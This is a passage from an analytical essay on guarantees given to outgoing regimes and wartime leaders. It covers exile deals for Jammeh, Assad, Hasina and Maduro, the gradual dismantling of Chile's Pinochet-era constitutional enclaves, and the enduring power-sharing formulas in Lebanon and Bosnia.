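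Jammeh chose exile in a dictatorship that was not a member of the ICC. Gambia's truth commission recommended in 2021 that he stand trial, and in December 2024 ECOWAS approved a special tribunal for crimes committed under his rule. ECOWAS was one of the three organizations that had pledged to respect his security, but his host government had protected him more reliably.

*The Justice Dilemma* lists Assad among the rulers who kept fighting because exile was no longer safe. In December 2024 he fled to Moscow as rebels took Damascus, and Syrians got almost nothing in return for his safety. He had fought for thirteen years and left only when his army had collapsed, so his flight hardly shows that exile offers work on such rulers.

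A Syrian court sentenced Assad to death in his absence in August 2026. Singh (2026), in *Where is Bashar al-Assad?*, notes that both the penalty and the trial in his absence are legal obstacles to extradition. In October, Georgy Borisenko, a Russian deputy foreign minister, told the broadcaster RTVI that the decision to grant asylum was final, as Observador reported in *Rússia reitera recusa em entregar à Síria presidente deposto Bashar al-Assad* (2026). He also said Moscow hoped to conclude agreements with Syria on Russia's military bases there by the end of the year. Russia has therefore kept Assad even though it wants something from the government seeking his return. Russia has also sheltered Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine since his fall in 2014, and Kyrgyzstan's Askar Akayev stayed there for 16 years, according to Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end or a launching pad for opposition*.

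Hasina, like Assad, left without a negotiated settlement. She flew to India in August 2024 as crowds marched on her residence, and a tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death the following year. In November 2026 Bangladesh's law minister said that his government had completed the legal steps and that the decision was now India's (Outlook India's *Sheikh Hasina Extradition* (2026)). Ten days later India's foreign ministry said it was still examining the request and called her possible voluntary return a separate matter, according to IANS's *Sheikh Hasina's voluntary return to Bangladesh separate from extradition request* (2026). A host can protect an old ally by examining a request indefinitely, without openly refusing to apply its extradition treaty, but this gives the ally no firm promise of protection.

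### Maduro and the people he left behind

Washington offered Venezuela's rulers a form of power-sharing before it offered Nicolás Maduro a way out of the country. In March 2020 the first Trump administration proposed that Maduro and his rival Juan Guaidó both give way to a five-member Council of State. Ramsey (2026) sets out the terms in *Updating the Democratic Transition Framework to chart a way forward in Venezuela*. The ruling party and the opposition would each have two members, who would elect a fifth as interim president, and new elections would follow within six to twelve months. The military high command would stay in place, and the United States would lift sanctions in stages. Democracy Digest reported that the American envoy, Elliott Abrams, said Maduro would have to step aside but not go into exile, and that he "could theoretically run" in the election. US prosecutors had charged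 Maduro with drug trafficking five days before the plan came out, which probably made the offer harder to trust.

By November 2025, with American warships nearby, the offer had shrunk. According to press accounts of a telephone call that month, Maduro told Trump he would leave if he and his family received a full amnesty, the ICC dropped its case, and Washington lifted sanctions on more than a hundred officials. Trump could not meet at least one of these conditions, because the US government does not control the ICC. He reportedly rejected most of them and gave Maduro about a week to go with his family to a country of his choice. Maduro stayed, and on 3 January 2026 US forces captured him and took him to New York for trial.

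Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and the party and the army kept their positions. The dictatorship remained without Maduro, as Matheus wrote that month in *Why the United States Shouldn't Run Venezuela* (2026). Those still in power needed a reason to risk an election.

Ramsey proposes updating the 2020 plan. If the two sides can't form a joint government, they could agree step by step on who sits on the electoral council and the supreme court. The armed forces would keep a role. The United States would ease sanctions in return for specific concessions, and withdraw oil and mining licences if the Venezuelan government stopped cooperating. The opposition leader María Corina Machado, who was not yet a national force in 2020, would need a seat at the talks. Ramsey also wants investigations and prosecutions at every level of the chain of command. That would make it hard to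 win over the high command, since some of its members would presumably be suspects.

An essay in the Journal of Democracy argues that the justice terms should be designed to draw officers away from the regime, since the opposition has electoral support but no armed force. But Rodríguez has less reason to bargain than Maduro had, because the United States now recognizes her government. Ramsey's plan works only if the United States is willing to withhold licences it wants to grant.

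### What makes an offer credible

A former ruler has little to give his host, so even modest foreign pressure may end the arrangement, as Krcmaric points out. Nigeria valued its relations with the United States more than it valued Taylor. A dependable host needs its own reason to resist such pressure. Russia may want its other clients to believe that it protects them, and a dictator who shelters another may one day need refuge himself. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch found that fleeing dictators tend to avoid democracies unless the democracy is an ally and a major power. This is a problem for mediators because the hosts a ruler trusts most are often the least likely to stop him from plotting a return.

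Treaties limit the choice further. ICC members must arrest people wanted by the court, and parties to the UN torture convention must either prosecute or extradite suspects they find on their territory. These duties depend on governments to carry them out, and they don't explain Taylor's case, since he wasn't tried by the ICC. But they do give other governments a legal basis for pressing the host, and a well-advised ruler will probably ask about them before accepting exile.

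An exile offer is most useful to the people making it while the ruler still commands forces that he can order to stand down, and he can trust it most if he hasn't yet ordered a massacre. Once prosecutors have charged him, the politicians making the offer may be unable to withdraw the case. The UN Security Council can suspend ICC proceedings, but only for a year at a time. Even if he hasn't been charged, nobody can promise that he won't be later. He also has to consider whether the host's government will last as long as he needs its protection. Jammeh was 51 when he arrived in Equatorial Guinea, whose president was 74.

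## Removing guarantees that have no end date

When Augusto Pinochet left Chile's presidency in March 1990, he did not need to go into exile, because he still commanded the army and his government had written the constitution under which his successor would govern. Most of the protections in that constitution had no end date. Elected governments took fifteen years to remove the unelected senators and twenty-five to replace the electoral system.

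Pinochet's lawyers drafted the constitution in private, and voters approved it in a 1980 plebiscite, when parties were banned and there was no electoral roll. It provided for another plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should rule for eight more years, and he lost by 55% to 43%. The Concertación, the winning coalition of Christian Democrats, Socialists and smaller parties, then won the presidency the next year with Patricio Aylwin as its candidate. Jaime Guzmán, the law professor who did most to shape the constitution, had planned for such a defeat. Fernández Cañueto (2021), in *Chile*, quotes his hope that opponents who came to power would have so few options that they would govern much as he wanted.

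### The enclaves

| Enclave | How it worked in 1990 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed senators | Nine sat beside 38 elected ones for eight years. The National Security Council named four, the Supreme Court three and the president two | Ended in March 2006 |
| Life seats | A president who had served six years became a senator for life | Ended in March 2006 |
| Commanders' tenure | The heads of the army, navy, air force and police served four-year terms, and the president could not dismiss them alone | Ended in 2005 |
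| National Security Council | The four commanders sat with four civilians. They also chose two of the seven constitutional judges | Advisory since 2005 |
| High thresholds | Constitutional amendments needed three-fifths or two-thirds of both houses, depending on the chapter | Lowered in 2022 |
| Two-seat districts | Every district elected two members, usually one from each large coalition | Replaced in 2015 |

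The president needed five of the council's eight votes to dismiss a commander. Even if all four civilians agreed, one commander had to vote against a colleague (Montes and Vial 2005, *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile*). Pinochet therefore remained head of the army until 1998 and then took up his life seat. Aylwin served only four years, too few to qualify for one. The right-wing parties offered to amend the constitution for him, but he refused, according to Pastor (2004, *Origins of the Chilean Binominal Election System*).

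The thresholds also covered "organic laws" on elections, the courts, military careers and much else, which Congress could change only with four-sevenths of the votes in both houses. The junta passed most of these laws before it left, and the new Congress could rarely muster the votes to change them.

### Two seats in every district

Each party or coalition could run a list of two candidates in a district, and voters chose one candidate. Officials then added up the votes for each list. The leading list won both seats only if it had at least twice the votes of the next one. If the second list had 31%, the leading list needed 62% to win both seats. With 60%, it won one seat and the second list won the other, but with 64% it won both.

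In western Santiago in 1989, the Concertación's two candidates won 31.3% and 30.6% of the vote, while Guzmán won 17.2% and his running mate 15.3%. The Concertación's combined 61.9% fell just short of twice the right's 32.5%, which it needed to win both seats. Guzmán therefore entered the Senate instead of Ricardo Lagos, a leading Socialist who had won 175,000 more votes.

Pastor found that a government lawyer, Arturo Marín, had proposed this system in 1984, although many Chileans assumed that the regime invented it after losing the plebiscite. Marín proposed it because he blamed proportional representation for the collapse of democracy in 1973. The junta adopted it only after its defeat and drew the districts after seeing the plebiscite results. The 20 least populated districts elected 40 deputies, while 7 urban districts with about the same total population elected 14.

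The western Santiago result makes the system look more unfair to the Concertación than it was nationally. In the 1989 elections for the lower house, the right won about two-fifths of both the votes and the seats that went to the two big coalitions. It would have done much worse with single-member districts, where simulations that Pastor cites give the Concertación 55 of 60 seats. A proportional system would mainly have helped small parties such as the Communists, who had 5–7% of the vote and no seats, according to the ACE Project, an online encyclopedia of elections. The Communists would presumably have voted to remove the other enclaves.

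### How nine senators changed the majority

The Concertación won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats in 1989, and the right won 16. Pinochet's government had overseen the choice of nine appointed senators, who joined the right and gave it a majority of 25 to 22.

| Decision | Votes needed with 47 senators | Votes needed with only the 38 elected | Concertación's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all senators | 24 | 20 | 22 |
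| Most organic laws (four-sevenths) | 27 | 22 | 22 |
| Most constitutional amendments (three-fifths) | 29 | 23 | 22 |
| Protected chapters (two-thirds) | 32 | 26 | 22 |

Without the appointed senators, the Concertación could have governed without the right's votes and changed most of the organic laws, since it also had the 69 deputies this required. It would still have been one senator short of the three-fifths majority needed to amend the constitution. The appointed senators were therefore the main protection for ordinary policy and the organic laws, but not for the constitution.

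Chile's appointed senators were a weaker guarantee than Myanmar's military seats because the senators always depended on elected right-wing politicians, whose interests could change. Myanmar's soldiers held enough seats to block amendments without any elected ally.

### The bargain of 1989

The Concertación would have faced worse terms if it had waited until it took office. The original constitution had only 26 elected senators, so the nine appointed ones would have made up more than a quarter of the Senate. It also required two successive Congresses to approve changes to the chapters on the armed forces, the National Security Council and the Constitutional Tribunal.

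After the plebiscite, about thirty people negotiated a package of constitutional changes in private. The moderate right-wing party, Renovación Nacional, drafted joint proposals with the opposition, and Pinochet's ministers accepted part of them. The package raised the number of elected senators to 38, dropped the requirement of two Congresses and legalized Marxist parties. It also added a civilian to the National Security Council, where the commanders had outvoted civilians by four to three. In July 1989, 85.7% of those who voted approved the package, according to *Reforma constitucional en Chile* (2006) by Cumplido Cereceda, who had been Aylwin's justice minister.

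Pinochet had a selfish reason to agree to the package, because an opponent was about to occupy the very powerful presidency he had designed for himself. The package abolished the president's power to dissolve the lower house and cut the first presidential term from eight years to four.

His government also closed a gap in the constitution. The drafters had forgotten to apply the two-Congress rule to the chapter on amendments, so a three-fifths majority could have rewritten that chapter and then changed the rest of the constitution under easier rules. The package raised the threshold for this chapter to two-thirds and put military promotions under an organic law, so the negotiation strengthened some of the officers' protections. Uggla (2018), in *For a Few Senators More?*, concludes that the process removed the most blatantly authoritarian clauses but kept the institutions that later constrained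 elected governments.

Montes and Vial think fear led the Concertación to miss a chance for deeper reform, since Pinochet probably lacked the support to stop the transition. They also suggest a less flattering motive, that the new government could blame a hostile Senate when it could not meet demands for higher wages and spending. Still, the caution is understandable, because nobody could be sure in 1989 what the army would do.

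### Fifteen years of failed attempts

Aylwin put economic policy first. He needed right-wing votes for a tax increase, and Renovación Nacional had signalled that it would reject constitutional changes. In 1990 Lagos, then his education minister, suggested restoring the president's power to remove senior officers, but Aylwin said it was the wrong time. Aylwin's later proposals failed in Congress. His successor, Eduardo Frei, sent a package in 1995 that would have abolished the appointed seats and restored control over the commanders, but he withdrew it for lack of votes. Montes and Vial count at least four failed attempts under the two presidents and mostly blame the Independent Democratic Union (UDI), a party further to the right than Renovación Nacional that Guzmán had founded.

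Lagos became president in March 2000. That July, senators from both sides introduced separate bills to abolish the appointed seats. Fuentes, in *A Matter of the Few*, describes the five years of bargaining that followed. Lagos's interior minister, José Miguel Insulza, resisted his own side's attempts to add other subjects to the talks because he wanted to remove the military's political role before improving anything else. Fuentes identifies fewer than thirty key participants, and newspapers gave the talks little attention.

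Congress ratified the reform in August 2005 by 150 votes to 3, and Lagos's signature replaced Pinochet's on the constitution. Appointed and life senators kept their seats until 10 March 2006, when the Senate shrank to its 38 elected members (Ríos Álvarez 2006, *La reforma de 2005 a la Constitución chilena*). The reform also let the president dismiss a commander after informing both houses.

### Why the right agreed

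Rojas, Menaldo and Albertus, in *Why elites sometimes undo their own constitutional privileges*, treat Chile as perhaps the clearest case of conservatives helping to dismantle rules that favoured them. Fuentes (2015), in *Shifting the Status Quo*, attributes the right's change of mind to short-term calculations about the balance of power. Montes and Vial trace this calculation to the Concertación's hold on the presidency since 1990, which let its presidents fill two of the appointed Senate seats, influence the choice of the other seven, and retire into life seats of their own.

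The Senate figures give this some support. The Concertación's share of the vote fell from 55.4% in 1993 to 50.5% in 1997, but its number of senators rose from 21 to 24. The most likely reason for the gain is that a new set of appointed senators took office a few months after the 1997 election.

Most appointed senators still supported the right in the early 2000s, but the right worried about the next set, due in March 2006. Under the old rules, the Senate would then have had 49 members. The Concertación won 20 of the 38 elected seats in the December 2005 election. With Frei, Lagos and the president's two appointees, it would have had 24 seats, one short of a majority, and the other seven appointed seats would still have been open.

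The reform still left the right in the minority, because its opponents' 20 seats were also a majority in a Senate of 38. The right gained only the hope of winning back an elected Senate at the polls, whereas under the old system its opponents might have added a life senator after every long presidency. Being in the minority posed a limited danger, because under either system the right had enough deputies to block changes to the organic laws.

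The right had acted on similar calculations before. In 1991 it supported local government elections, without which Aylwin would have appointed more than 300 mayors. In 1997 it accepted a reform of the Supreme Court that gave the Senate a veto over the president's nominees.

This kind of self-interest explains the changes to the Senate better than the changes to the army's powers. The right's bill of July 2000 left out military powers, and a party that expected to lose the next presidential election had no obvious reason to let the president dismiss commanders. The damage to Pinochet's reputation from his arrest in London and the later discovery of his secret bank accounts abroad probably mattered more. Joaquín Lavín, the right's candidate, had nearly beaten Lagos by keeping his distance from the old regime. The army's new commanders also wanted to restore its reputation, and they depended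 on the government for promotions and equipment. By 2005 the right would have lost votes by defending the army's privileges, and the officers themselves were no longer asking it to.

### The last seats to go

The two-seat system survived the reform of 2005. The Concertación had proposed proportional representation, but the right refused to discuss it. The two sides compromised by moving the system from the constitution to an organic law, but they left the number of deputies in the constitution, so a substantial change would still need a three-fifths majority. Lagos complained to Fuentes that sitting politicians "made constitutional reforms with a calculator".

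The political theorist Camila Vergara argues instead, in New Left Review, that the Concertación kept the system because it had come to benefit from it. In 2001 the coalition won 52.5% of the lower house with 47.9% of the vote, while the right won 47.5% with about 44%, so both had something to lose from reform. The Concertación could propose reforms without much risk as long as the right was certain to vote them down, though that doesn't prove its proposals were insincere.

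In 2014 Congress removed the number of deputies from the constitution. The next year Michelle Bachelet's second government passed a proportional system with 155 deputies, elected from districts with three to eight seats. Borel, in *Reformas constitucionais e aprofundamento democrático no Chile*, calls the two-seat rule the military government's last legacy in the political system, though the amendment thresholds lasted longer. Vergara objects that the new district boundaries and counting formula still favoured large coalitions. But they also let in newcomers such as the Frente Amplio, a left-wing alliance founded in 2017, which won 20 seats that year.

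### What the delay did to Chilean democracy

Just before the 2005 reform passed, Montes and Vial wrote that the enclaves had "slowed but not impeded" social, economic and political change. Chile had held regular, clean elections, its economy had grown faster than at any time in a century, and presidents had finished their terms with high popularity. Linz and Stepan, among others, had expected that democracy could not consolidate until the enclaves were gone. Montes and Vial don't recommend Chile's route, but they think an authoritarian constitution that its authors obey can give democrats a usable starting point.

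The evidence on stability is strong, but Guzmán also wanted stability. The drawbacks are harder to see because they consist largely of laws that governments never proposed.

Siavelis (2009), in *Enclaves de la transición y democracia chilena*, focuses on the harm done by habits that politicians acquired. The two-seat system forced the Concertación's parties to stay together, so their leaders shared out ministries by party quota and decided among themselves who would run where. They negotiated laws privately before Congress debated them and treated Pinochet's economic model as untouchable. Siavelis calls these habits "transition enclaves". He grants that many of them helped at first, particularly the quotas, which gave each party a reason to stay in the coalition. But he argues that by 2009 they had produced a crisis of representation and would be very hard to remove without electoral reform.

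Voter registration fell from 92% of eligible Chileans in 1988 to 77% in 2004, which is consistent with his account. Young people were especially unlikely to register. The 2005 reform was an example of what he describes, since a few dozen politicians and lawyers rewrote the constitution without asking the public.

Vergara goes further and argues that removing the enclaves changed little, because equally conservative people replaced the life senators and inequality persisted. This seems too strong a judgement on the whole reform. An elected president who can dismiss the head of the army is in a very different position from Aylwin, who could not, even if tax rates stay the same.

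In October 2019 an increase in metro fares in Santiago set off the largest protests in decades. Fernández Cañueto traces them partly to the 1980 constitution, under which the Concertación kept winning elections but could not move far from the right's policies. A direct link is doubtful, because the appointed senators had been gone for thirteen years. The policies they had protected could still have caused anger, especially over private pensions and the cost of education. But Ecuador also had mass protests that month, even though it had adopted a new constitution by referendum in 2008. Chile's constitution probably explains the protesters' demands better than it explains why they protested.

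### Two drafts and two refusals

A year before the protests, Tsebelis (2018), in *Veto Players and Constitutional Change*, argued that Chile's amendment rules were so hard to satisfy that any new provisions would probably be symbolic. A reply, *If You Can Fix It, Why Replace it?*, accepted that reform was difficult but pointed out that Chileans had built a working democracy by amending the constitution piece by piece.

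The protests changed what right-wing politicians would accept. In November 2019 most parties agreed to amend the constitution so that voters could choose to replace it. *Deepening Democracy?* reports that an elected convention would have to approve each article by a two-thirds majority, and that voters would then decide on the whole text in a referendum with mandatory voting. In October 2020, 78% of voters chose to replace the constitution.

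The right won fewer than a third of the convention's seats, so the other delegates could write the text without it. Voters rejected the convention's draft in September 2022 by 62% to 38%. In a second body, elected in 2023, the right-wing parties together had enough votes to write a text alone. The largest of them was the Republican Party, which stands to the right of the UDI. Voters rejected that body's draft too, in December 2023, by about 56% to 44%.

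The amended 1980 constitution therefore remains in force in 2026, but it is much easier to change. In August 2022, before the first referendum, Congress lowered the threshold for all constitutional amendments to four-sevenths. Early in 2023 it lowered the requirement for passing organic laws to a majority of all members. These two votes removed much of what was left of Guzmán's design but received far less attention than the failed drafts.

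### Working under rules that the other side wrote

An opposition in the Concertación's position has its best early opportunity to change the rules between the old regime's defeat and the handover. The outgoing rulers can still change them by decree, and they have just learned that the powers they created for themselves will pass to their opponents. The opposition should first ask for easier amendment rules and more elected seats, because other reforms depend on them. It should also check what the regime is adding in exchange.

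Reformers in office need to count votes, as in the Senate table above, to find out which protection is blocking them. In 1990, abolishing the appointed seats would have let the Concertación change the organic laws, while slightly lowering the three-fifths threshold would not have been enough by itself.

Reformers can also use the old regime's powers until the old elite wants to abolish them. In Chile, presidents from the Concertación filled appointed Senate seats and promoted officers, and after ten years the right proposed an elected Senate. This approach takes patience and several election victories. Reformers may also be tempted to keep a rule once it benefits them, so they should ideally commit publicly to a replacement while the rule still hurts them.

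Insulza's narrow agenda removed the appointed senators and the commanders' tenure from the constitution, but it left the electoral system in place for another ten years. If a rule cannot be abolished yet, moving it from the constitution into an ordinary or organic law reduces the number of votes a later government will need to change it. Replacing the whole constitution is riskier. Chileans twice elected a drafting body in which one side could ignore the other, and twice voted down the draft, so a reformer who wants a new constitution should probably set a voting threshold that neither side can reach alone.

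## When an interim formula becomes permanent

Chile's right took fifteen years to vote to abolish the appointed senators. Politicians in Lebanon and Bosnia still govern under the formulas that ended their wars more than thirty years ago. The guarantees in both countries went to wartime leaders and the religious or ethnic communities they led, all of whom expected to stay in politics. Neither country had an old regime leaving office.

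The formulas in Lebanon and Bosnia were nevertheless both supposed to lead to a different system. Lebanon's constitution calls its formula interim. Jadaliyya's *The Magic of Mutual Coexistence in Lebanon* points out that this is unusual, because most countries that share power among communities don't promise to stop doing so. Bosnia's constitution contains no such promise, but when Bosnia joined the Council of Europe in 2002, it committed to reviewing its election rules within a year.

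### Temporary since 1926

Lebanon adopted its constitution under French rule in 1926. Article 95 gave the religious communities fair shares of public jobs and cabinet posts "à titre transitoire" (as a temporary measure), but it did not specify the size of the shares or an end date.

Lebanon's Maronite Christian and Sunni Muslim leaders agreed on how to divide power at independence in 1943, in an unwritten agreement called the National Pact. According to *La Constitution libanaise de 1926 à Taëf* (Koch, 2005), the pact gave the presidency to a Maronite, the prime minister's office to a Sunni and the speaker's chair to a Shia. Parliament and the cabinet would have six Christians for every five Muslims. Muslim movements came to resent the Maronite president's power, and this resentment was one cause of the civil war that began in 1975.

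In October 1989, surviving members of Lebanon's last pre-war parliament met in the Saudi city of Taif and agreed on terms for peace. They moved much of the president's power to the cabinet and gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament. They also called the abolition of political sectarianism "a fundamental national objective", to be reached by a phased plan (quoted in Peace Accords Matrix's *Education Reform*). Parliament wrote the political terms into the constitution in 1990. Peace Accords Matrix's *Taif Accord* reports that the new 108-seat chamber further divided its seats among 18 recognized sects. Parliament has had 128 seats since 1992.

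Koch notes that Taif changed the quota without abolishing it. The earlier constitution had hardly mentioned how communities shared power, so the amendments that promised to end the formula were also the first to write it down properly. The amendments did not specify the sects of the three top officeholders, which still rest on custom dating from the pact of 1943. Repealing Article 95 would therefore not by itself open the presidency to a Muslim.

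### The step that nobody had to take

| Step in Article 95 | Who has to act | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elect a parliament with equal Christian and Muslim seats | Voters | The first post-war election | Done in 1992 |
| Take measures to end political sectarianism by a phased plan | That parliament | None | No plan adopted |
| Form a national committee under the president, with the speaker, the prime minister and other public figures | The article names nobody | None | Never formed |
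| Study the means, propose them to parliament and the cabinet, and follow up the plan | The committee | None | Never begun |
| Until then, share cabinet posts fairly and the top grade of public jobs equally | The cabinet | Until the plan is complete | Still in force |

The process stopped at the third step. The drafters wrote that a committee "will be formed" but didn't say who must convene it or choose its other members, and they set no penalty for failing to form it. In *L'article 95 de la Constitution libanaise* (2020), the law students Abboudy and Bou Sreih read the article as letting parliament form the committee by a simple majority, and note that it doesn't settle whether the president or prime minister could refuse to join. If the president refused, the committee would have no chair, and even a full committee could only make proposals.

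The rule on parliamentary seats works in much the same way. Article 24 gives Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats until parliament passes an electoral law free of sectarian restrictions. This would be an ordinary law, so it needs only a quorum of sixty-five members and a majority of those present, but no such majority has formed in thirty-six years.

A deadline might not have been enough. The Taif Agreement did give the militias six months to disband, and most of them gave up their heavy weapons in 1991, when Syria's army was there to enforce the deadline. Hezbollah, the Shia movement then fighting the Israeli occupation in southern Lebanon, kept its weapons with Syria's approval.

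Article 95 also ended sectarian allocation in the lower grades of the civil service and barred reserving any senior post for a particular community, but in practice the army commander is still a Maronite. Appointments to the lower grades were supposed to be based on merit "in accordance with the requirements of national accord", and politicians have used that phrase to bring the quota back. In 2019 President Michel Aoun asked parliament to interpret the article after a dispute over people who had passed civil service exams but were still waiting for posts because too few of them were Christians.

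The parties to the Taif Agreement carried out its power-sharing provisions but not its plan to end power-sharing. The Peace Accords Matrix gives the agreement an implementation score of 59.26 out of 100 after ten years, but the score covers the whole agreement, so this difference isn't visible in it.

### Lebanon's order of business in 2026

In February 2026 Prime Minister Nawaf Salam called for applying Article 95 in full, according to LBCI's *Salam calls for applying Article 95 in full, reforming Lebanon’s sectarian system* (2026). He proposed confining sectarian seats to a new Senate and removing quotas from the existing chamber. This is probably the most promising idea, because it gives nervous communities a new guarantee in place of the old one. Article 22 already provides for the Senate, but only once the first non-sectarian chamber is elected. It also leaves the Senate's exact powers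 vague, so members would have to vote to give up their reserved seats before they knew what they would get in return.

They also disagree about what should come first. Samy Gemayel, who leads the Christian party Kataeb, told a Justice Ministry meeting on Article 95 that the country must deal with illegal weapons before it can discuss its constitution freely (Kataeb's *Gemayel Warns Against Rushing Constitutional Changes Without Addressing Core Issues*). In late November, Libnanews' *Accord de Taëf* (2026) described a similar dispute. The Shia cleric Ahmad Kabalan wanted a chamber elected outside the sectarian framework, while another Shia cleric, Ali al-Khatib, stressed Israel's withdrawal from Lebanese territory. Each condition is reasonable, but together they let almost anyone delay the start.

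Even the meaning of the reform is unclear. Annahar's *Lebanon’s unfinished peace* (2026) lists, among the unfinished parts of Taif, an electoral law "outside sectarian constraints" that would still divide seats equally between Christians and Muslims.

On 9 March, a week after Hezbollah's rocket fire had drawn Lebanon into a regional war, parliament voted to postpone the May election and extend its own term by two years. L'Orient Today (2026) reports that the vote was 76 to 41, with four abstentions, and that the main Christian parties had accepted a delay but wanted a shorter one. Members had extended their terms before (Reuters, 2026), and the parliament elected in 2009 sat until 2018. By October there was talk of staying until 2030, but Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu’en 2030 ?* (2026) found no decision or agreement to do so.

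### Who may govern Bosnia

Bosnia's constitution is an annex to the peace agreement that the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia negotiated in Dayton, Ohio, in November 1995. It divides the country into two "entities", the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and the Serb-majority Republika Srpska. It also names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples" and calls everyone else "Others".

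Bosnia's presidency has three members. Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniak and a Croat, and voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb. The upper house of parliament, the House of Peoples, has five Bosniak, five Croat and five Serb delegates, chosen on the same territorial lines. A Serb who lives in the Federation therefore can't stand for the presidency, and neither can a Bosniak or Croat who lives in Republika Srpska. Jews, Roma and people who decline to name an ethnicity can't stand in either entity.

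Three vetoes protect these groups from being outvoted:

| Veto | Who uses it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Entity vote | Members of either house from one entity | Two-thirds of them, which in the lower house means 10 of 14 from Republika Srpska or 19 of 28 from the Federation |
| Vital interest, in the House of Peoples | The delegates of one people | 3 of 5. The measure then needs a majority within each people's group |
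| Vital interest, in the presidency | An outvoted member | Support within ten days from two-thirds of the Republika Srpska assembly, or of that people's delegates in the Federation's upper house |

A constitutional amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the lower house and the consent of the upper house, and the entity veto also applies. Ten members from Republika Srpska can therefore block any change to the rule that gives them this power.

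### What Strasbourg could and couldn't do

Dervo Sejdić is Roma and Jakob Finci is Jewish. In 2007 the election commission confirmed to Finci in writing that he could not stand for the presidency or the House of Peoples because of his origin. Both men complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled for them in December 2009, by 14 votes to 3 on the House of Peoples and 16 to 1 on the presidency.

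The judges accepted that the exclusions had served a legitimate aim in 1995, when ending the killing required the consent of the three warring peoples. They also accepted that Bosnia might not be ready for simple majority rule. But they found that the country had changed and could share power without barring everyone outside the three groups. In the strongest dissent, Giovanni Bonello doubted that judges in Strasbourg knew the danger had passed and thought they were too quick to disturb an arrangement that had stopped a war.

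Reform had nearly succeeded before the judgment. In April 2006 the lower house voted on a package that would have replaced the three-member presidency with a single president and two deputies elected by parliament. It got 26 of the 42 votes, two too few to pass. American and European mediators tried again without success in 2009 at Butmir, a military base near Sarajevo.

Reform after the judgment became tied to a dispute that Sejdić and Finci had not raised, over how the Croat member of the presidency is elected. Each voter in the Federation may vote for either the Bosniak or the Croat member, and Željko Komšić has won the Croat seat four times, largely with Bosniak votes. The main Croat party therefore refused to open the presidency to Others unless the same reform ensured that Croats would choose the Croat member. Bosniak parties thought this would divide the country further. The talks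 of 2012–13 and 2021–22 broke down largely over this question.

The court kept finding against Bosnia:

- Azra Zornić, who calls herself simply a citizen of Bosnia, won in 2014. The judges said that more than eighteen years after the war there could be no further reason for keeping the rules.
- Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak from Srebrenica in Republika Srpska, won in 2016, as did Samir Šlaku, an ethnic Albanian.
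- Svetozar Pudarić, a Serb living in the Federation, won in 2020.
- Slaven Kovačević complained about his right to vote, because he could choose only among candidates from particular groups. He won in 2023, but in June 2025 the court's Grand Chamber declared his case inadmissible without deciding whether the voting rules discriminate.

Bosnians kept electing presidents under the condemned rules in 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022. The European Union had made compliance a condition for bringing an association agreement into force, but it dropped that condition in 2014, and the agreement took effect the next year. The European Court of Human Rights can declare that a rule violates the convention, but it can't rewrite a constitution, and the people with the power to do so have no reason to fear the court. In Uruguay, by contrast, a government that already wanted to prosecute could use the Inter-American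 Court's ruling to justify a law it had the votes to pass.

### The supervisor without an end date

The Dayton agreement also created a High Representative, a foreign official who oversees the civilian side of the peace. In 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, the group of governments and organizations behind the office, let the High Representative impose laws and dismiss officials. The council intended the office to be temporary. In 2006 it decided to close the office by the middle of 2007, then postponed the closure by a year. In 2008 it replaced the date with five objectives and two conditions that Bosnia had to meet first, and the office is still open.

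Christian Schmidt, the latest holder of the office, resigned in 2026. Mavrak (2026), in *Schmidt odlazi, Amerikanac od 1. srpnja privremeno na čelu OHR-a*, reported that the council's steering board had again failed to agree on a successor and had put Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, in charge from 1 July. This arrangement was supposed to last until 14 July at most. On 9 October, Šajinović (2026), in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći*, reported that Washington and the European governments still could not agree. Katić, in *Ukidanje, selidba ili podrška?*, recorded that Bosnia's own parties were also divided, with some opposing the office, others wanting to move it to Brussels and others supporting it.

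Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, proposed appointing a last High Representative with one task and a clear deadline (Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026)). The deadline may not hold, since the governments that would set it have already set one before and moved it. But conditions for closing the office have worked even worse than deadlines, because politicians who benefit from foreign supervision, or from complaining about it, can keep a condition unmet.

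### Why these promises keep themselves

Geddes doubted that anyone would enforce a guarantee once its beneficiaries had left office. In Lebanon and Bosnia the beneficiaries stayed in office, so they enforce the guarantees themselves. The power-sharing formula solved the commitment problem by giving every side a permanent place in the institutions that would have to abolish the formula.

A party that competes for a seat reserved for its community has to beat only rivals from that community. Opening the seat would bring in new rivals and perhaps no new voters, so party leaders have a reason to resist it. Many Lebanese Christians also have a reason to resist, because their community holds half the seats but makes up about a third of the population by most estimates. Nabih Berri has been speaker of parliament, an office that custom reserves for a Shia, since 1992. When he proposed forming the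 Article 95 committee around the start of 2010, Christian leaders objected and nothing came of it.

A Bosniak voter might prefer a party that ignores ethnicity but expect most Serbs and Croats to vote for the toughest defenders of their own peoples. Voting for that party might then only weaken the Bosniak side in the next dispute over a veto. If enough people in each community reason this way, hardliners win in every community, and their success confirms the fears that led people to vote for them. Patronage gives people another reason to support their community's party wherever getting a job or a hospital bed depends on knowing someone in it.

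Bosnian parties also have a veto, which South Africa's National Party lacked when it gave up its cabinet seats early. A Bosnian party that left office would lose the power to block other parties' decisions.

### Defenders and critics

The political scientist Arend Lijphart made the best-known case for such formulas in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977). He called the system consociational democracy and gave it four parts: a governing coalition of all the main groups, proportional shares of seats and jobs, a mutual veto, and self-government for each group in its own affairs. He argued that majority rule in a deeply divided country can keep one group out of power for good, which gives its members little reason to accept elections. He also thought that sharing power could reduce divisions until the arrangement was no longer needed. Dutch Catholics, Protestants, socialists and liberals shared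 power for decades, and by the late 1960s their divisions had softened enough for ordinary party competition.

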